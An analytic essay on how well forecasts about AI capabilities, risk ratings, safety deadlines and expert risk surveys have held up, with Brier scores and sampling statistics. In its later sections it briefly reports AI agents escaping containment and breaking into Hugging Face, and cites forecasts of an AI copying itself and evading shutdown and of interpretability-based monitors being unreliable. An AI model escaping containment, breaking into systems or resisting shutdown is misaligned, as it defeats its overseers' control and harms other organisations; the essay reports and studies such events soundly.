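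Four of the questions were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the original 2023 version, the company rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The survey used the "pre-mitigation" ratings, which describe a model before OpenAI adds safeguards, and asked whether the company would report a higher one by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Rating needed for "yes" | Median forecast | Outcome |
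|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | Void |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, though. If their probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, all three ratings would still rise 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65 = 12% of the time, and the expected Brier score would be 0.23, not far below the actual one. But the questions weren't independent, because one better model can raise several ratings. That makes it more likely that all three rise together, up to a maximum of 30%, the probability given to the least likely of them. The outcome therefore wouldn't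 be very surprising even if the forecasts were exactly right.

The score also depends heavily on how AI Digest resolved the questions. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its framework with one that dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. By then two questions had already resolved "yes" because OpenAI had rated its Deep Research system medium on cybersecurity and o3-mini medium on autonomy. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the other two. But Epoch AI's final table lists "yes" for the chemical and biological question, so the rating under the new framework evidently counted.

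One could also argue that persuasion should have resolved "no", because OpenAI never reported a high rating for it. The choice makes a large difference:

| Chemical and biological | Persuasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Void | 0.26 |
| Yes | No | 0.23 |
| Void | Void | 0.14 |
| No | No | 0.13 |

The last row uses a very literal reading, in which a rating in the new category doesn't count as a rating in the old one. The same forecasts look poor or fairly good depending on whether it counts, a decision the forecasters could hardly have anticipated.

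These milestone questions are partly about the world and partly about what a group of experts will say, because they resolve on ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, and those ratings involve judgment. A cautious company may declare a threshold crossed before the evidence is conclusive, while another may be slow to admit it. Some respondents expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report higher risks.

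### Why forecasters missed the biology threshold

The 30% forecast accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total error. Under OpenAI's framework, a model could get a high rating by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. It could also get one by giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, meaningfully better help that enabled them to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, known or novel.

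Epoch AI read respondents' written reasons. Many argued that a model would struggle to come up with a truly novel threat, and Epoch thinks they were right. But they also doubted that a model could give real help to people with little training, and Epoch judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition. Either condition was enough, so the overall probability had to be at least as high as that of the likelier one, however strong the argument against the other.

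Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI wrote in its documentation for Deep Research that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold in the near future. Someone who answered the survey question after reading this would surely have said more than 30%.

Eight forecasters in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which copied the questions, made much the same mistake. At one point they gave the chemical and biological threshold a 25% chance of being reached.

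Specialists seem to have done no better. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025) asked superforecasters and biology experts about the subject, and Epoch AI describes them as "drastically underestimating uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. This suggests that the error in the AI Digest survey was not just due to its junior respondents. However, it adds little as a second case, because both groups were forecasting the biological knowledge of language models in about 2025, and the same development surprised them both.

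The survey's largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, an area with obvious potential for harm. Respondents expected the top score to reach 62% by the end of 2025, and it reached 82%. The survey listed the best score so far as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, so the outdated figure explains about half of the miss.

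Many forecasters had also reasoned that labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, and they made a similar argument about OpenAI's risk ratings. Both arguments pushed their forecasts in the wrong direction. AI developers were more willing to report dangerous abilities than these forecasters expected, at least in 2025.

### Developers' deadlines

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left.

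Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

These two statements don't count as overly optimistic forecasts, because both were goals and neither deadline has passed. OpenAI called its goal extremely ambitious and wrote that success wasn't guaranteed. In his essay, Amodei set a goal for 2027 but forecast that interpretability will probably become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035.

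A company can sensibly announce a deadline it expects to miss. Suppose its managers think they have a 25% chance of solving a problem in four years, and that a public deadline will attract good researchers. If they fail, a critic who treats the deadline as a 100% forecast will give them a squared error of 1, while scoring their actual belief would give 0.06. A deadline can't be scored as a forecast without a stated probability, and a long list of missed deadlines would mostly show how ambitious the deadlines were.

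Aims still carry some information, because people rarely announce a goal they consider impossible. Later developments also bear on whether the goals will be met. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks fully, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

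That makes Amodei's target look unlikely to be met, though the outcome isn't settled. A tool could detect most problems and still be too unreliable to depend on alone, and the essay didn't define "most" or "reliably". The deadline is also unclear. Anthropic has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost 13 months if it means before the year ends.

OpenAI's target would be even harder to judge. Disbanding the team does not show that the problem will remain unsolved, because other people at the company and elsewhere kept working on it. If somebody announced a solution in July 2027, there would be no benchmark to confirm it. Alignment researchers would probably have to be asked whether they agreed that the problem was solved, which would turn the target into a question about expert opinion.

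### Is safety progress overpredicted?

Steinhardt's worry has since become the more general claim that people expect too much progress on safety and too little on capabilities. There is very little evidence for this. When a reader in one online discussion asked which safety predictions were behind such a remark, the only one anyone offered was the CIFAR-10 forecast for June 2022.

That leaves one scored forecast on the safety side, which was off by 3.8 points, an error the forecasters had considered reasonably possible. It also means little that robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks to fall short. If one was going to fall short for reasons unrelated to safety, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be robustness.

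Another possible explanation for the contest's results is that the forecasters had a decent sense of computer vision but failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve. Two of the benchmarks tested language models, and two tested vision. Both vision forecasts were close, while both language forecasts were far too low. On the second vision benchmark, which involved recognizing actions in videos, the best score was 75.3%, against a forecast of 73.0%. The contest's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it had no safety benchmark for language models.

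The claim about capabilities is also uncertain, since progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review, found that the predictions it evaluated about 2025 mostly overestimated how far AI capabilities would advance. It warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions, which predates the jump in language models and which Open Philanthropy lists among earlier work, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred.

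Even if forecasters were equally good at predicting safety and capabilities, differences in who makes the forecasts could explain why safety progress looks overpredicted. Safety goals come largely from the people trying to achieve them, who have reason to name an early date, while forecasts of benchmark scores more often come from outsiders with no stake in the result. A fair comparison needs the same people to forecast both, and the Hypermind contest is the only one of these records in which they did.

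A benchmark's popularity may also matter. Benchmarks that attract forecasters tend to be ones that AI companies are competing on, whereas CIFAR-10 robustness mainly concerned academic researchers. A year of slow progress on it might reflect how few people were working on the problem and how little they could spend. That would still be a good reason to expect slow progress on similar safety problems, but the expectation should change if a large company starts funding work on one of them.

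Another possible source of safety forecasts is the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that makes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them itself. The scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* has 69 graded predictions, of which four carry the label "Safety":

| Prediction, shortened | Period | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A major research institution stops publishing key work over geopolitical concerns | 2018–19 | Hit |
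| A major AI company substantially changes how it is governed | 2019–20 | Miss |
| Investors put over $100 million into dedicated alignment organizations | 2022–23 | Hit |
| An AI-driven cyberattack triggers an emergency NATO or UN debate | 2025–26 | Partial |

Two of the four safety predictions were hits, about the same as the overall rate of 48%. With half credit for partial hits, the safety predictions score 63%, against 57% for all 69. None of the predictions had a probability attached, so there is no way to calculate a Brier score or check calibration. The grading can also be generous. The prediction about alignment funding was graded a hit because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion, although Anthropic spends much of its money on building advanced AI.

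These four predictions are about secrecy, corporate governance, funding and diplomacy, not whether a safety method will work, so they don't show whether people overpredict progress in safety research. The State of AI Report has three more safety predictions open for 2027: that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model, that a deployed agent will copy itself elsewhere and keep running after its original is shut down, and that US labs will launch products to defend against AI cyberattacks. The first two are dangers, and the third would come true once the products launched, even if they stopped no attacks.

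## How much does expert opinion on AI risk move between surveys?

Many expert-opinion questions resolve on the next wave of a survey, so it helps to know how far answers have moved between waves. Some have moved much more than others. In ESPAI, which has the longest record on AI risk, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 waves, which were only about fourteen months apart.

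### Three waves of ESPAI

The table draws on *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the first three waves. A dash marks a figure missing from their comparison.

| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of that outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
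| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | – | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that failure to control AI does so | – | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting safety research prioritized more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Share calling the alignment problem very important or more | Lower | Over half | 54% |
| Share calling it harder than other AI problems | Lower | Over half | 57% |
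| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The comparison stops at 2023, so neither the table nor the counts below include the 2024 wave.

Researchers rated the "alignment problem" as more important and harder in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. In the version used here, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a highly capable AI would carry out its instructions literally, even if nobody wants the result. However, researchers didn't generally think the problem deserved more work at the time than other problems in AI. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 31% thought working on it was more valuable and 30% thought it was less valuable.

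Part of any change between waves is chance, because each wave reaches a different set of researchers. Drift is a change too large for chance in sampling to explain. If a share is *p*₁ among *n*₁ people in one wave and *p*₂ among *n*₂ people in the next, the standard error of the difference is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

and chance alone will rarely produce a difference of more than two standard errors. Three of the changes in the table come out like this:

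| Change | Respondents | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize safety research more, 2016 to 2022 | 167, then 263 | +19 points | 4.8 points |
| Prioritize safety research more, 2022 to 2023 | 263, then 1,329 | +2 points | 3.1 points |
| At least 10% on an extremely bad outcome, 2022 to 2023 | 559, then 2,704 | −10 points | 2.3 points |

The first and third changes are about four standard errors, so they count as drift. The second could easily be chance.

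The rise in support for safety research may understate how much opinion changed. Respondents were asked how much society should prioritize this research compared with now. If society does more of it each year, a researcher with a fixed idea of the right amount should become less likely to answer "more".

The fall in the last row is surprising because the period included the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI, which one might have expected to worry researchers more. The mean fell too, from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions.

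### Why the median stayed at 5%

A forecaster who looked only at the median would have missed that fall. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. If all the answers are put in order, they fall into three blocks:

- 42% of respondents gave less than 5%.
- 20% gave 5% or a number between 5% and 10%.
- 38% gave 10% or more.

The median respondent is in the second block, mostly people who answered exactly 5%. About 8 in every 100 respondents would have to switch from that block to a lower answer to bring the median below 5%, and up to 12 in every 100 would have to switch to a higher one to bring it above 5%.

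The median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but it was fairly secure in 2023 and much less so in 2022. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, so another two or three in every hundred would have been enough to raise the median. It would probably have jumped straight to 10%, since few people answer 6% or 7%.

Changes in the share of worried researchers are a better basis for judging the next wave than the fact that the median has never changed. If that share rose from 38% back to 48%, the median would still be 5%. For the median to rise, the share would have to grow by more than any recorded change between two waves.

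### How often does a median change?

Other ESPAI questions enlarge the reference class to eight median probabilities that can be compared across waves. Four are in the table above (extremely bad outcomes, extremely good outcomes and the two extinction questions). The other four concern what would follow HLMI. Researchers gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. They gave a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty.

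Six of the medians cover three waves, which gives two comparisons each, and the extinction questions cover two waves, which gives one each. That makes 14 comparisons:

| Gap between waves | Comparisons | Median rose | Median fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 14 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Over the six-year gap between surveys, the estimated chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while the estimated chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years of HLMI rose from 50% to 60%.

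The base rate of a change is therefore 2 in 14, or 14%, and the base rate of a rise is 1 in 14, or 7%. These figures are less reliable than they look because all eight comparisons for 2022 to 2023 use the same two surveys. Anything that kept one median from changing could have done the same to the others, so the eight together provide more evidence than one independent comparison but much less than eight.

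The record also looks less steady if a survey from outside ESPAI is included. In 2019, a team led by Baobao Zhang surveyed researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and published the results in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. With that survey included, the series runs 5%, 2%, 5%, 5%, and the median changed between surveys two times out of three. There's a case for leaving it out, since a different team ran it and defined advanced AI somewhat differently, but only by leaving it out can a forecaster say the median never changed.

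### Dates move much more

The forecast date for HLMI, when machines could do every task, changed by 1 year and by 13 years between surveys. The date for full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation, moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, although the two events sound nearly the same.

These dates move more than the 5% partly because of how AI Impacts calculates them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averages all the curves and finds the year where the average reaches 50%. Nearly any change in anyone's answers shifts that year slightly, while a median of round numbers, like the 5%, doesn't change until enough people's answers cross it.

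The average curve is also quite flat, which makes modest changes in probability look large when expressed in years. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. On a straight line between those points, the chance by 2047 would have been

10% + 40% × (2047 − 2029) / (2060 − 2029) = 33%

In 2023 the figure was 50%, so a shift of 13 years amounts to about 17 percentage points, a real change but less dramatic than it sounds. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and found it far larger than chance would produce.

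A change in the analysis alone can move a date. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 2059, but it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning, according to the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. Such changes could therefore decide a forecasting question about whether the date will move by a year.

Researchers have moved their predicted dates both earlier and later. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved their dates earlier for 21 of 32 narrower tasks and later for 11, an average shift of one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks whose dates can be compared with those from 2016, 15 had moved later and three earlier.

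Researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner without becoming more worried about it. This can happen because the question about outcomes asks them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. Someone who moves their forecast from 2060 to 2047 doesn't need to change their answer about outcomes unless they think an earlier arrival leaves too little time to prepare. So a forecaster shouldn't take news of faster AI progress as a sign that the risk median will rise by a similar amount.

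### Asking the same people again

Repeated surveys of different people can't show how many individuals changed their minds. If half of all researchers became more worried and the other half less worried, the overall result might not change. LEAP can show individual changes because it surveys the same panel repeatedly.

In its first wave, in summer 2025, panelists spread 100% over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society up to level 10. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The panelists gave the chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match each level, and they answered again in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average level that each group expected:

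| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level. These large rises and falls mostly canceled each other out.

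Even when the average answer barely moves, the share of experts giving a particular answer can cross a threshold. The proportion who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, while the average moved by only a fifth of a level. Someone who had bet in 2025 that a majority would think level 8 most likely in the next survey would have won. For forecasting whether a share will cross a threshold, how close the last result was to it matters more than how stable the average is.

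The LEAP result comes from one question asked twice, nine months apart, and that question was about the size of AI's impact, good or bad. It therefore provides little direct evidence of how stable opinions on risk are. The second round also ended in May 2026, before that summer's incidents and warnings.

For its 2019 survey, Zhang's team went back to a smaller panel of people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 and asked them about HLMI again. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few took part that this could have been chance. The result is still a reason to be cautious about dates, because the 14-year delay is about as large as the 13-year shift in the opposite direction that came with ChatGPT, and a forecaster can't tell from the panel alone whether anyone's view changed.

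### Does debate change experts' minds?

Unlike the people in those panels, who answered on their own, XPT participants tried to persuade one another. They forecast alone at first, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The organizers paid for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

The organizers found very little convergence, and the largest disagreement was about AI. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The experts' figure is rough because there were few of them, and Grace and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%.

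The XPT's participants may have had too many subjects to cover, since they also debated nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a study on AI alone, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 22 people: a "concerned" group of experts and a "skeptical" group of mainly superforecasters. By the end, neither group had moved much toward the other. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptical group's was 0.12%.

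The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between the groups by about one point, or 5%.

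The size of that figure matters for anyone who expects a single dramatic event to change expert opinion. Part of the reason is that people with consistent beliefs have already allowed for what might happen. Suppose that someone who puts the risk at 20% thinks there is a 25% chance of a "yes" on the crux, and that a "yes" would raise her estimate to 26%. Then a "no" must lower it to 18%, because

0.25 × 26% + 0.75 × 18% = 20%

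Her best guess about her future estimate is therefore her present one. Real people aren't this consistent, and a shock nobody considered could move them further. But the study suggests that even informed people looking for evidence that would change their minds don't expect to find much within a few years.

The study is small, and the institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly. People with a firm position may be less likely to change their minds than the typical ESPAI respondent, who has probably thought less about the subject. The XPT and the adversarial collaboration are best read as a lower limit on how much opinion can change in a survey of thousands of researchers.

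### Do the warnings of 2026 show a shift?

Events in 2026 may test how stable expert opinion on AI risk is. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support international work on ways to pace the automation of AI research. The same month, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its development, and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for long.

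In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reported a warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of the race to superintelligence. Several researchers at leading companies publicly backed Coxon. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described a "growing alarm" inside the industry.

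"Growing" describes a change, which these statements can't establish without an earlier measurement of the same people. Nanda's figure would have been unremarkable in 2023, when between 38% and 51% of ESPAI's respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Coxon's account also suggests that people already held these beliefs but kept them quiet. Common Dreams reported that, in the resignation statement, Coxon described many colleagues as "privately" holding fears of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade.

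*Pacing the Frontier* is even harder to use as a measure of opinion. Its signatories chose to sign, so their number doesn't show what share of their colleagues agreed. The statement they endorsed is also fairly mild. It supports developing tools that would make a slowdown possible, which people could endorse whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. People could sign for that reason even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

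Some of those beliefs probably did change, since an AI breaking into another company is the kind of event that ought to affect people's estimates. But even a large change among employees of the leading companies might hardly show in ESPAI, which samples everyone who publishes at the main AI venues. Suppose that such employees made up 10% of respondents and that, in 2023, they had held the same views as everyone else. If every one of them then came to give at least 10%, the overall share doing so would rise from 38% to

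0.9 × 38% + 0.1 × 100% = 44%

and the median would still be 5%. The public warnings are therefore evidence for a higher median mainly if researchers elsewhere, especially in universities, came to share the concern.

### The November survey on slowing down

A survey reported in November seems at first to show exactly that. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. There are two earlier results to set beside it, but neither question was the same:

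| Survey | What researchers answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | Which rate of global AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 38% faster |
| Survey covered by Tech Brew in 2025 | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | About 40% no, 29% yes |
| Survey reported in November 2026 | Whether to slow or stop frontier development | More than half for slowing or stopping |

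The ESPAI question went to 675 people, so its 35% has a standard error of just under 2 points. Sampling error in that survey can't explain a gap of more than 15 points, but the wording might. ESPAI respondents had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, and the most cautious answer available was "much slower". The November result counts both people who want to slow down and those who want to stop, and it concerns only the most advanced systems. A researcher could want frontier companies to slow down and still hope for faster progress in AI for medicine.

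The 40% in Tech Brew (2025) is no better as a starting point, because it doesn't measure support for a slowdown. Someone who rejects developing AI "as quickly as possible" may be happy with the present speed.

The November figure should count as the answer to a different question, from a sample that nobody has matched to ESPAI's. It is consistent with a real shift in opinion, and after the summer of 2026 a shift in that direction is more likely than not. But it gives no reliable estimate of the size of the shift, because subtracting 35% from it would combine any change in opinion with the effects of using a different question and sample. The figure also concerns policy rather than probability. Researchers could favor a slowdown because they trust AI companies less, while their estimates of the chance of extinction stay the same.

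Newer publications don't always report newer opinions, either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models ESPAI's extinction question and compared their answers with those of AI researchers. The paper came out in November 2026, but its 1,321 human answers are from the 2023 wave. If it were counted as a new survey of researchers, it would look as if their opinion hadn't changed in three years.

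### Groups differ more than waves do

In February 2026, organizers polled people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields. The 59 whose answers are public gave a median probability of 25% (mean 34%) for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That median is five times ESPAI's, but it doesn't show that experts' estimates rose between 2023 and 2026, because most people invited to such a meeting already work on the danger.

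| Group | Asked in | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT experts on AI | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| ESPAI respondents | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The outcomes aren't identical, and disempowerment is broader than extinction alone. Even so, the highest median is more than sixty times the lowest, while the ESPAI median did not change across its first three waves.

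The people who speak publicly about AI risk may also differ from the rest of the field. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) because they suspected that a few powerful voices dominated the public debate.

A modest change in who answers can therefore do what three waves of changing opinion did not. Take the 2023 ESPAI sample, in which 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and replace a share *x* of it with people like the summit's attendees. If all of the newcomers give at least 10%, the median passes 5% once

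(1 − *x*) × 38% + *x* × 100% > 50%

which happens when *x* is a little over 19%. Swapping one respondent in five would be enough to raise the median, without a single researcher having changed their mind.

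## How far does the result depend on how the survey is run?

A survey's wording and analysis can change its result more than a year of events does. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But AI Impacts also found larger gaps in 2023 between researchers who answered in the same month but saw different wording. An outside analyst then got another large shift by processing the same answers differently.

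| Difference | Effect on the date of a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Asking in 2023 instead of 2022 | 13 years earlier |
| Asking for the chance by a given year instead of the year with a given chance | 17 years later |
| Merging the questions on tasks and occupations, and using a median | 26 years later |
| Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks | 69 years later |

### Asking for a year or for a probability

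AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the HLMI question. Half said how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with consistent beliefs should give answers that fit the same probability curve either way, so any gap between the two groups beyond chance is a framing effect, a difference caused by the wording of the question.

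*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from 2023. Researchers who named years put the 50% point 20 years away, while those who gave probabilities gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. The 10% point was also later among those who gave probabilities, at 10 years instead of 5.

After Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's curves, the two forms of the question gave 17 and 34 years, or about 2040 and 2057. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight both equally, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two groups' answers. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. As long as AI Impacts keeps using both forms equally, most of the effect cancels out in comparisons between waves. Even the later 2023 figure was sooner than the combined figure of 37 years in the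 2022 survey, so the wording did not cause the shift between those waves.

A forecaster can't rely on that when a different team runs the next survey. If that team asked only for probabilities, its date might be a decade later than ESPAI's even if the experts in both surveys held the same opinions.

### Tasks or occupations?

The 69-year gap between HLMI (every task) and full automation of labor (every occupation) is harder to explain. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates should be close, but they were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

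Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who forecast the date of full automation had first done the same for four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work, or forgotten the instruction to judge whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

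It is easy to mistake a forecast of feasibility for a forecast of adoption. The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

The blogger thezvi argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that researchers can't mean both dates. He would treat 2047 as their real view and use 2116 only for comparison with other answers to the same wording. That may be sensible for estimating when AI will arrive, but both dates matter equally as a record for forecasting the next survey, since a forecasting question resolves on the answers to whichever wording it uses.

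Adamczewski found that reports of the survey mention the earlier HLMI date far more often than the later date for occupations. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) says that its headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations. Adamczewski's reanalysis merges the two questions. It also takes the median of respondents' curves, where AI Impacts took the mean, though Adamczewski has very little confidence in using the median. The same answers then give a 50% chance by 2073, 26 years later than the published HLMI date.

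AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for later waves. The code can also reproduce the old method, so the headline date need not change. But anyone writing a forecasting question about whether "the ESPAI date" will move should specify the survey question and the method.

### When a narrower danger looks more likely

Wording also affects the answers about extinction. One version of ESPAI's question covers extinction or similar disempowerment from any future AI advances. Another covers only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one.

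Different people answered the two versions, but chance is a poor explanation. The means were 19.4% among 661 people and 16.2% among 1,321. Given how widely the answers varied, the standard error of that difference is

√(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) = 1.2 points

so the gap of 3.2 points is nearly three standard errors. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022. Naming a way for the disaster to happen probably makes it easier to imagine.

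Research connected with the XPT found a much larger effect. Its organizers showed some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". According to Grace, their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. She doubts that ESPAI's respondents have such tiny numbers in mind when they write 5%, because someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. She also notes that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Still, a survey that switched to "1 in X" could report a far lower median than ESPAI's, so a forecaster should check for such changes before looking at any trend.

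### Heaping and chance

Heaping, the clustering of answers on round numbers, helps explain why ESPAI's median stayed at 5% while opinion moved. If 52% of respondents answer 5% or less, the median can't rise above 5% until that share falls below half.

Joshua Blake, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), guessed that many researchers write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". If so, the number reflects a vague attitude, and researchers may not change it when the evidence changes modestly.

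In 2022 the share answering 5% or less was close to 52%, and that wave was small enough for luck to matter. If 52% of all researchers would answer 5% or less, the standard error of that share in a random sample of 2,700 is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 2,700) = 0.0096

or about one percentage point. Smaller samples have larger errors:

| Number of answers | Standard error | Chance that a sample puts the share below half |
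|---|---|---|
| 2,700 (about as many as in 2023) | 1.0 point | 2% |
| 1,580 (the size of the 2024 wave) | 1.3 points | 6% |
| 559 (as in 2022) | 2.1 points | 17% |
| 149 (the broader extinction question in 2022) | 4.1 points | 31% |

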